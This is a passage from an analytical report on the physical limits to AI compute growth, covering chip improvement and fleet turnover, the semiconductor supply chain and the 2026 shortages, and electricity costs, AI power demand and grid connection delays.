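Chip improvement has also required ever more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates semiconductor companies' research effort by dividing their research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that effort rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. By 2014, each researcher was therefore contributing one-eighteenth as much to growth as in 1971.

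Some of this research improved chips in ways that a transistor count leaves out, such as faster designs, so researchers' productivity may have fallen by less than the estimated 18-fold. The pattern still fits the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues, in which steady improvement takes ever more attempts. Companies can sustain the rate of improvement as long as rising sales pay for more research. If research budgets levelled off, chips would probably improve more slowly.

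### From a better chip to a better fleet

Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips, and a new chip comes out that is three times as fast. The company could replace 250 old chips a year, or keep them all and add 250 new ones a year. The table compares the total speed of its fleet, with the initial speed set to 1, with the effect of a training method that needs a third of the compute.

| Years after launch | Replace 250 chips a year | Add 250 chips a year | Switch to the new method |
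|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3 |

Replacing chips takes four years to produce the gain that the method gives immediately. Adding chips instead of replacing them eventually produces a larger gain, but the fleet then needs space and power for twice as many chips.

New chips keep getting better while the company is buying. If it spends the same amount each year and retires chips after $N$ years, and price-performance grows by a factor $g$ a year, its fleet's speed as a share of what the same money would buy in the newest chips is

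$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{g^{N-1}}\right)$$

With $g$ at 1.49 and $N$ at 4, the share is 61%, which puts the fleet about 15 months behind the newest chips. If the company keeps chips for ten years, the share is 30% and the lag is three years. In both cases the fleet improves by 49% a year once the cycle is running, so keeping chips longer increases the lag but doesn't change the fleet's rate of improvement. If chips start to improve faster or more slowly, the fleet takes $N$ years to reach the new pace. Four years is realistic for the largest training runs. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

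The world's stock of AI chips is young because buyers have added to it so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by December. Blackwell chips made up nearly half of all the compute sold from 2023 to 2025, although Nvidia began selling them in volume only in late 2024. If the stock grew by half in a year instead of tripling, only a third of it would be new, and a better chip would take longer to improve the stock as a whole.

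*Defying Moore* gives a typical design time of about 18 months for an advanced chip. Dally estimated that a new GPU then takes one to two years to make an impact, depending on testing and on how quickly programmers adapt their software. Together, these estimates imply that an improvement takes roughly two and a half to three and a half years to go from the start of design to widespread use, even when the fleet is growing fast. Meanwhile, better software can speed up the chips already installed. According to HardverFokusz.hu, software alone made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round of MLPerf.

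## Chip factories

The cost of a calculation on a new AI chip falls by about a third a year, but the number of chips available depends on factories that take years to build. Nearly all AI chips outside China go through the same four stages, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Three other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the dies and memory into a finished chip. China's Huawei relies on a separate chain, which Epoch AI estimates produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

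### From lithography machine to finished chip

TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of circuits onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, and the process repeats for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, print many of the other layers.

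In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. It planned to make 30% more of each in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring EUV output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If output kept rising 30% a year, the total number of machines in use, including older ones, would eventually grow at the same rate. AI chips would get only part of the increase, because makers of phone chips, PC processors and memory need the same machines.

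Customers have to order ASML's machines early. Most of the orders it took in the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, a wait of one to two years, according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML can also raise output without shipping new machines, by selling upgrades that let installed ones process more wafers. Service and upgrades brought in 3.3 billion of its 11.7 billion euros of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

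TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for logic chips at 3nm and 5nm, the two generations that AI chips mostly use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Its revenue should grow by about 44% in dollars in 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the company's October call with analysts. Wafer output has probably grown more slowly, because the newest and most expensive wafers make up a rising share of sales. TSMC expects output at 2nm, its latest generation, to double in 2027, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

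SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, the most expensive part of an AI chip. The 4.1-fold yearly growth in the memory bandwidth of AI chips overstates how fast these companies' factories have grown, because each generation of HBM is also faster. More of the layers in new memory chips now need EUV, so memory makers are also waiting for ASML's machines. ASML's managers told analysts that its memory business had grown 75% because customers were adding capacity for both HBM and ordinary memory, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

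The last stage is advanced packaging. In its CoWoS method, TSMC places the logic dies and stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC already makes some five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions 9 and 14 times that area. Each larger package uses more packaging capacity, so capacity has to grow faster than the number of chips.

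TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity too. Packaging brought in a little over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and in January 2026 the company expected that share to be in the low teens for 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. If the share rises from 11% to 13% while total revenue grows 44%, packaging revenue grows by a factor of 1.7.

| Stage | Suppliers | Latest growth | Lead time for more supply |
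|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | about 65 machines in 2026, then 1.30 times as many in 2027 (+30%) | one to two years from order |
| 3nm and 5nm wafers | TSMC, for the vast majority | TSMC revenue 1.44 times in 2026 (+44%) | about a year and a half for a known process, five to seven years for a new one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | bandwidth shipped on AI chips about 4.1 times a year (+310%) | at least the wait for EUV machines |
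| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for nearly all CoWoS | revenue roughly 1.7 times in 2026 (+70%) | probably shorter, since the shortage of early 2025 eased within the year |

The growth figures are not strictly comparable, because two are revenues, one is a count of machines and one is a measure of speed. But they show that the supply of lithography machines is growing more slowly than the things that depend on it.

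### The cost of a factory and the time to build one

Chips get cheaper per calculation while the factories that make them get more expensive. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises 19% a year. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the new money would probably pay for four or more factories, according to the transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is an average of at most $25 billion each. The total includes packaging plants, which need less expensive equipment, so a wafer factory probably costs more than the average. Under Rock's law, a factory that costs $25 billion in 2026 would have cost about $12.5 billion in 2022 and would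 cost $50 billion in 2030.

A more expensive factory can still lower the cost per transistor if it fits enough extra transistors on each wafer, but the step from 5nm to 3nm barely lowered it.

These sums limit the number of companies that can compete. TSMC spent $15.7 billion on factories and equipment in the second quarter of 2026, or 39% of its revenue. It raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It plans to spend 70–80% of that on advanced processes and 10–20% on packaging, testing and other work.

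Money does little to shorten the first stage. Wei estimated that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. Customers also have to design products for the process and try them on test chips before they commit. TSMC's next generation, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, so by that estimate work on it began between about 2021 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the current boom, in the middle of that period.

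Adding capacity for a process that already works is much quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3nm factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. It may have prepared the site before the announcement. When it made the announcement, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory but was still installing equipment, and it expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, most of a year later.

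Chip factories are built on site, and their location affects their cost. TSMC's new factories abroad are more expensive to run than those in Taiwan, and the company expects them to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later.

### How AI outgrew the factories

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to a summary of Epoch AI's work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). No stage of the chain has expanded its factories at that pace. The growth in AI compute is the product of three yearly factors:

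$$G = k \times s \times p$$

Here $k$ is the growth in total factory output, $s$ is the growth in the share of that output that goes to AI chips, and $p$ is the growth in calculation per wafer.

Suppose $p$ equals the yearly gain in performance per chip, about 1.6, and total output grows 20% a year. For $G$ to be 3.3, AI's share of output has to grow by a factor of 3.3/(1.6 × 1.2), or 1.7, each year, which is a fivefold rise over three years. A rise that large was easily possible because AI's share started small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. On these assumptions, their share three years earlier was about 2.4%.

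The same four companies used more than 90% of the world's supply of the other two parts, CoWoS packaging and HBM, by value in 2025. Taking the rest would raise their supply by at most 11%, and only once. Since then, making more AI chips has required new packaging lines and more HBM, though memory makers can still add HBM capacity by converting lines that make ordinary memory.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Better chips and more chips contribute about equally to the 2.5-fold growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same balance among the largest machines, with each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year.

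How long AI can keep taking logic capacity from other products depends on how fast its demand for wafers grows. If AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per wafer grows 1.6-fold, demand for wafers grows 1.56-fold a year. But designers also make chips faster by putting more silicon in each one, which uses more of each wafer. If half of the gain per chip, on a logarithmic scale, comes from extra silicon, demand grows about 2.0-fold a year, or 2.6-fold if total AI computing power also returns to growing 3.3-fold a year. The table starts from AI's 12% share in 2025 and assumes that total capacity grows by 10% or 30% a year.

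| Yearly growth in AI's demand for wafers | Years to reach half of capacity (capacity +10%) | Years to reach half (capacity +30%) | Years to reach all (capacity +10%) | Years to reach all (capacity +30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 times (+56%) | 4.1 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| 2.0 times (+100%) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 2.6 times (+160%) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

In the middle row, AI chips take half of advanced logic capacity by late 2027 or late 2028. They could never take all of it, because phones and PCs would still need some, and so would the ordinary processors (CPUs) in data centres. AI agents need many CPUs alongside the AI chips, and TSMC has to divide its leading-edge wafers between the two. It earns 66% of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes both, and only 22% from smartphones. The capacity that AI can still take from unrelated products is therefore probably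 much less than the remaining 88%. Once the share stops rising, AI compute can grow only by a factor of $k \times p$ a year, which is about 2.1 if capacity grows 30% and calculation per wafer 60%.

### The shortage of 2026

The tightest stage has changed several times. Packaging held back AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and by the end of 2025 HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint. That December, a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. In January 2026, TSMC's managers named their own wafers as the main bottleneck for AI. By July, Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, while Chuang (2026) blamed memory in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. These accounts are compatible if all the stages are close to their limits, because expanding one stage would then make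 another the bottleneck.

In October ASML said that its planned output of lithography machines would also fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. In January it had said that its supply would not limit deliveries in 2026 and that there was "plenty of time" to prepare for 2027.

Profit margins give some idea of how far memory prices have risen above costs. Wei told analysts that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%. At that margin, customers pay about $7.10 for memory that costs $1 to produce. TSMC's margin was 67.7%, up from 62.3% two quarters earlier, so its customers paid about $3.10 for each dollar of cost. If a memory maker had started with a margin of 50% and its costs had stayed the same, it would have had to raise prices 3.6-fold to reach 86%. Falling costs could explain part of such an increase in margin, but nothing in the recent history of memory suggests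 that they fell enough to explain all of it.

Memory's share of AI chip costs was rising even before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at about 13% to 14%. Part of the increase came from chips containing more memory.

The shortage also affected people who were not buying AI chips, because the companies that make HBM also make the memory in phones, cars and games consoles. Prices rose in all of these markets in 2025. By mid-2026 Wei was warning that expensive components were hurting sales of consumer products. TSMC's revenue from smartphones fell 4% in the second quarter while its revenue from high-performance computing rose 20%.

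TSMC has been more restrained on price. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC wants them to succeed. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that he has also denied favouring some customers when capacity is tight. Lower prices keep customers loyal, but they also leave TSMC with more customers than it can supply.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

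A chip factory costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is full. If TSMC writes off a $25 billion factory over five years, the cost is $5 billion a year however much it sells. At two-thirds of capacity, that cost per wafer is 50% higher than at full capacity. Memory makers faced this problem again in 2023, when the pandemic boom in phones and computers ended, prices collapsed and they made heavy losses.

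Forecasts from customers are a poor guide to how much to build, even when the customers are honest. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Suppose three cloud companies each expect to win half of a market that will need 100,000 wafers. Their orders add up to 150,000, so if TSMC built for all three, a third of its capacity would sit idle.

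TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts and checks them against other evidence. Its staff look at the location, buildings and equipment racks of AI data centres to make sure customers will use the chips instead of storing them. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then. TSMC gave a three-year spending plan during the pandemic boom, but in July 2026 it declined to do so again and said only that spending over the next three years would be far higher than over the last three.

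TSMC also risks little by building too slowly, at least for a while, because customers who cannot get enough wafers have few other suppliers and need years to switch.

### New supply

High prices still give each supplier a reason to expand. Suppose three memory makers each sell 100 units at $7 per unit, and each unit costs $1 to make, so each company earns $600. If all three add 30% and the price falls to $5, each earns only $520. But if one expands alone and the price falls to $6.30, that company earns $689 and its rivals earn $530 each. Each company does better by expanding, whatever the others do, as long as the extra profit covers the cost of the new factory. This incentive probably contributed to past gluts, and it is a good reason to doubt that shortages can last for many years.

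Suppliers have announced large expansions. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, and intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next several years. Analysts' forecasts of its 2027 capital spending average $75 billion, 21% above the midpoint of its 2026 budget, and UBS expects $90 billion, 45% above the midpoint. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and the 30% capacity increases it had already announced needed no new buildings.

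Companies have also found quicker ways to get more from existing plants. TSMC is converting equipment from 5nm to 3nm production and moving work between generations. Packaging has more potential suppliers than lithography. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* puts Taiwan's share of AI chip packaging at 90% in 2024, excluding HBM assembly, but Intel and Samsung are competing for the work. Wei welcomed a rival packaging method because chips packaged elsewhere still need wafers, which earn TSMC most of its money.

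Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip-making project, TeraFab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. A newcomer that developed its own process would need the same five to seven years as other chipmakers.

One buyer's chip supply can rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their total computing power doubled. New factories cannot explain such a large increase in three months, so Google probably took capacity from other products or used wafers that TSMC had started earlier.

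Most of the new capacity will arrive between late 2027 and 2028. A shortage of ASML's machines may delay some of it. TSMC said in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. If that is right, the shortfall that ASML announced three months later will mostly affect memory makers and TSMC's competitors, and HBM could stay scarce even as wafers become easier to get. Wei said in October that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand for wafers would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC added capacity.

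## Electricity

A chip draws about a kilowatt while it runs, and the cost of generating that power has changed differently for each technology. In Farmer and Lafond's data, solar panels got about 10% cheaper a year, gas power stations showed no clear trend and American nuclear electricity became more expensive. The price of electricity may matter less to an AI company than how long it has to wait to get it.

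### Coal and gas

In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and Jessika Trancik split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into eight parts, such as the price of coal and the cost of building the plant. Between 1902 and 1970 a kilowatt-hour became 90% cheaper, a fall of 3.3% a year. Of that fall, 55% came from improvements in efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. Another 26% came from running plants for more of the day. Early plants needed frequent repairs and had few customers outside the hours of street lighting.

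Those two gains cannot happen again, because no plant can run more than 100% of the time and physics limits efficiency. The heat cycle of a typical modern coal plant could convert at most about 46% of the fuel's energy into work. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other machinery leave about 70% of that, or 32% of the fuel's energy. The American average reached 32% to 34% around 1960 and has stayed there.

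Because efficiency has stopped improving, the price of coal sets a floor under the cost of coal power. That price has had no lasting trend in 150 years. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik point out that coal is a traded commodity. If traders could foresee a steady fall, they would sell until the price had already fallen, so only unpredictable changes remain. This argument explains why nobody can forecast coal prices, but it does less to explain why a century of better mining machinery failed to lower them. Perhaps miners used up the easiest seams about as fast as their equipment improved.

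The cost per kilowatt of building a power plant fell for decades, then doubled between 1970 and 1987. Sulphur scrubbers add about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Plants also became smaller, which by a rough estimate raised the cost per kilowatt by 41%. Multiplied together, these increases account for a factor of 1.7. Longer construction times and lower productivity probably explain some of the rest of the rise, but economists have never fully accounted for it.

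The flat record for gas power stations is weaker evidence, because it covers only ten years. But gas plants, like coal plants, are heat engines with a physical limit on efficiency, and crews assemble both on location. Farmer and Lafond also note that gas, like coal, costs about what it did in 1890. Gas also exposes buyers to sudden shocks. In 2026 the Middle East crisis cut off nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. Average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. American prices barely changed.

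### Why American nuclear power became more expensive

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 American plants and found that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15, a learning rate of −115%. Planners usually assume that later copies of a reactor will cost less than the first, and one international guideline assumes that each doubling cuts the cost by 6%.

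Costs also rose for each of the four standard designs that American utilities built in large numbers. These designs were analyzed separately because an industry-wide average could hide designs that got cheaper. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

A comparison of 61 items in the budget of one standard reactor design in 1976 and 1987 attributed 72% of the increase to indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor model had stayed the same. A government review in 1988 listed new safety rules, design changes during construction, repeated work and low morale among the causes.

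Regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only some of the increase to safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Such problems depend on the site and the year, so a standard reactor design does little to prevent them.

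Other countries may have controlled reactor costs better than the United States. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, but there are few independently verified figures for their costs. In France, costs fell when the same firm built several plants of one model. Technology companies are now betting that small, factory-built reactors will avoid the American cost increases. Their agreements to buy power from such reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Factory production could lower the cost of the reactor itself, but the supervision and site work that drove up American costs would remain.

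### Why solar panels got cheaper

The cost of a solar panel fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt between 1980 and 2012, or 9.8% a year after inflation. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, traced the fall to its causes with a formula for the cost per watt:

$$C = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma\,\eta\,y}\left[v\rho p_s + c + \frac{p_0}{A}\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{-b}\right]$$

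The three terms in the square brackets are the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, each for a given area of panel. Silicon cost depends on the thickness of silicon used, including waste ($v$), its density ($\rho$) and its price ($p_s$). Other materials cost $c$. Factory costs depend on the area of each silicon wafer ($A$), the size of the factory ($K$) relative to a reference size ($K_0$), and the cost per wafer at that reference size ($p_0$). Dividing by efficiency ($\eta$) and by the share of products that pass inspection ($y$) turns cost per area into cost per watt. Both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are constants.

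Modest gains multiply in this formula. Between 1980 and 2012, manufacturers cut the silicon needed for each square centimetre by a factor of 6.3, and the price of silicon fell by a factor of 4.8. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% and the share of good products from 75% to 95%, which together cut the silicon cost per watt by another factor of 2.4. Multiplied together, these changes reduced that cost by a factor of 73, from about $11 to about 14 cents.

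The factory-size term works differently because $b$ is 0.27. Between 2001 and 2012, the typical factory's output rose 41-fold, from about 81,000 panels a year to 3.35 million. Since $41^{-0.27}$ is 0.37, this growth alone cut factory costs per wafer by 63%.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
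| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by the kind of effort that produced them. Research and development contributed most over the whole period, and economies of scale came close to it after 2001. Learning by doing, the gradual improvement from repeating routine work, contributed much less. The sorting involves judgement, since the same change can come from both the laboratory and the factory floor, but the order stayed the same when they tested other classifications. For solar panels, then, Wright's law mostly reflects research and bigger factories, both of which a growing market paid for.

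A solar farm also needs mounting frames, wiring, electronics, land and labour. Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that these other costs had recently fallen more slowly than the cost of panels, while Baumgärtner and Farmer found that panel costs and the other costs have fallen equally fast since 1990. The periods differ, so both may be right. The other costs matter more as panels get cheaper. If panels are 30% of a farm's cost, halving their price makes the farm only 15% cheaper.

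Batteries belong with solar panels because factories also make them in large numbers from small, identical units. The patent-based estimate for batteries and fuel cells is a 12% yearly fall in unit cost (1.14 times as much per dollar), close to the measured rate for solar. Solar power needs storage more as it spreads, because cheaper panels lower the cost of electricity at noon but not at 8 p.m. In California and South Australia, wholesale electricity prices were negative for about 20% of the hours in the first half of 2026, and in several European markets, midday and evening prices differed by $600 per megawatt-hour during the June heatwaves.

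### Does the price of electricity matter for AI?

Suppose a company builds a one-gigawatt site for AI. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip draws about 1,000 watts. If the rest of the server, networking and cooling add 500 watts per chip, the site can run about 667,000 chips. At $34,000 each, the launch price of Nvidia's H100, the chips cost $22.7 billion, or $5.7 billion a year if they last four years. At full power, the site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year.

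| Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Share of chips plus electricity | Change in total cost from the $60 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.26 billion | 4% | −4% |
| $60 | $0.53 billion | 8% | none |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | 16% | +8% |
| $240 | $2.10 billion | 27% | +25% |

Doubling the price of electricity from $60 would raise the total cost by about 8%, and free electricity would lower it by the same amount. Better chips, by contrast, have cut the cost of calculation by about 24% every year since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's long-run estimate. Electricity's real share of the total is smaller than in this example, which leaves out the building, the networking equipment and the staff. That share should stay roughly constant as chips improve, because the power drawn per dollar of chips has barely changed.

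Delay is much more expensive. If the chips arrive a year before the power, the company loses a quarter of their useful life, worth $5.7 billion, or almost 11 years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. It could pay an extra $160 per megawatt-hour for four years to avoid that delay and still break even. A careful company would order the chips later and avoid most of this loss, but it would give up a year's profits and perhaps lose customers to rivals. In either case, it has good reason to pay far above the normal price for power that comes sooner.

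### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity and 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The IEA expects total use to grow 14% a year, reaching 950 TWh in 2030, and use by AI-focused centres to grow 25% a year, tripling over the same period.

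Data centres would add about 93 TWh a year to global electricity demand. This is modest next to the IEA's forecast, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, that all uses together will add roughly 1,100 TWh a year. But data centres cluster in a few regions, and a single site can need as much power as a city.

The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. Better algorithms and chips both contribute. If simple AI text queries replaced all ordinary internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Total use still rises because more people use AI and give it larger tasks. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

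The IEA raised its forecast for 2030 by only 5 TWh between 2025 and 2026, despite a surge in investment, because shortages of equipment and grid capacity make faster growth less likely. The forecast implies that if electricity for AI grows 25% a year and chips do 29% to 40% more calculation per watt each year, AI compute can grow only by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, compared with about 3.3 a year since 2022. Either growth in compute will slow sharply, or AI-focused data centres will use much more electricity than the IEA expects. The IEA sees a chance of higher demand, mainly after 2030, once investment in new supply has had time to take effect.

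### Waiting for power

Before it can switch on, a large data centre needs a power station with spare output, transmission lines with spare capacity, transformers to lower the voltage, and the grid operator's permission to connect. Kauf's (2026) slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, list gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, alongside memory chips and advanced packaging. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the same IEA research, gives waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

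Manufacturers' order books support the figure for turbines. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025. In July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By November its orders were still strong but had slowed (Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*).

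The wait for a grid connection varies by place, and developers make it longer by requesting power for many sites that will never go ahead. The sites that do go ahead often request a larger connection than they use at first. Grid planners therefore have the same forecasting problem as TSMC. Building for every request may leave other customers paying for idle lines, but waiting for proof of demand delays the projects that will go ahead.

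The IEA expects electricity use in 2026 to rise 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States, the two countries that lead in AI. Grids store little electricity, so generation has to grow at about the same pace. China also starts from more than twice the American total, so at these rates it adds over five times as much electricity each year. A new data centre disrupts a grid less when the grid is already expanding that fast. Worldwide, the IEA forecasts growth of 3.6%, or roughly 1,000 TWh, of which solar power should supply around 600 TWh.

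By October 2026, people in the chip industry often complained about power. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an industry forum named the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding as limits on American AI data centres.

### Ways around the grid

Developers can shorten the wait by generating their own power or by requiring less from the grid. The table gives rough costs for the one-gigawatt site above. The equipment prices are assumptions, meant for comparing each option with a yearly chip cost of $5.7 billion.

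| Option | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas plant | 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts at $2,000 per kilowatt | $2.6 to $3.4 billion, plus fuel |
| Fuel cells | electricity at $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 | $0.53 billion a year |
| Batteries | four hours of full power at $200 per kilowatt-hour | $0.8 billion |
| Cutting use at peaks | half power for 100 hours a year | $32 million a year in idle chips |

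**On-site gas.** A data centre isolated from the grid needs its own spare turbines, because it can't draw on other power stations when one breaks down. AI servers also change their power draw by more than half within a second. The IEA therefore calculates that an on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. The extra turbines come from the same factories with the same five-year queue, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas would power large data centres sooner. Estimates of American proposals range from 47 gigawatts in Kauf's slides to 70 gigawatts in *The IEA Weighs in*, but only 5.6 gigawatts of the larger total were under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Even at full output all year, 27 gigawatts would supply 237 TWh, a quarter of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use.

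**Fuel cells** make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it to turn a turbine. Factories build them as small units, so a site can start with a few and add more without waiting for a large turbine. They generally cost more per kilowatt than big gas plants. A developer might accept the higher cost because, in the worked example, even doubling the electricity price adds only about 8% to the cost of chips and power. The site still needs a pipeline to supply the gas.

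Batteries can smooth sudden swings in an AI site's demand and power it through the few hours when the grid is short of electricity, but they cannot replace power stations because they generate none themselves. Most grids have spare capacity outside peak hours, so a site that can draw on batteries at the peak is easier to connect. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

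**Cutting use at peaks.** Some grid operators could connect a site sooner if it agreed to use less power when supply is tight. Running at half power for 100 hours a year would lose the equivalent of 50 full hours, or 0.6% of the year's computing. By this estimate it is by far the cheapest option, but electricity demand often peaks when people are using AI, and a pause in one part of a large training run can hold up the rest. Companies with several sites can move some of the work elsewhere. The IEA recommends such flexible connections, but most data centre operators still prefer an ordinary grid connection, which is meant to supply power at all hours.

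### Two classes of improvement

Generating equipment and delivered power need separate classes, because the first can get cheaper while the second stays slow and expensive.

| Measure | Generating equipment | Delivered power |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | watt of capacity | megawatt-hour at the site, at the hour the site needs it |
| Yearly change in unit cost | solar panels −10% (1.11 times as much per dollar); gas plants about flat; American nuclear rising | coal power −3.3% (1.034 times) until 1970, with no lasting fall since |
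| Yearly growth in quantity | solar panels about 37% in cumulative production (1.37 times) | world 3.6% (1.036 times), China 5.5% (1.055 times), United States about 2% (1.02 times) |
| Lead time | about five years for a large gas turbine | set by the slowest of plant, line, transformer and permit |
| Class | hardware-like, fastest for panels and batteries | site-built |

Solar panels and batteries behave about as much like chips as anything in electricity does. But delivering power takes several parts, and a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another. A developer with a warehouse full of cheap panels still needs land, a transformer, and either a power line or many batteries.

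## Data centres and the use of AI

Even when chips and power are available, someone has to build the data centre, and people have to learn to use the models that run there. Building data centres has become slightly more expensive each year. A new model reaches its users almost instantly, but companies may need years to gain much from it.

### What a data centre costs

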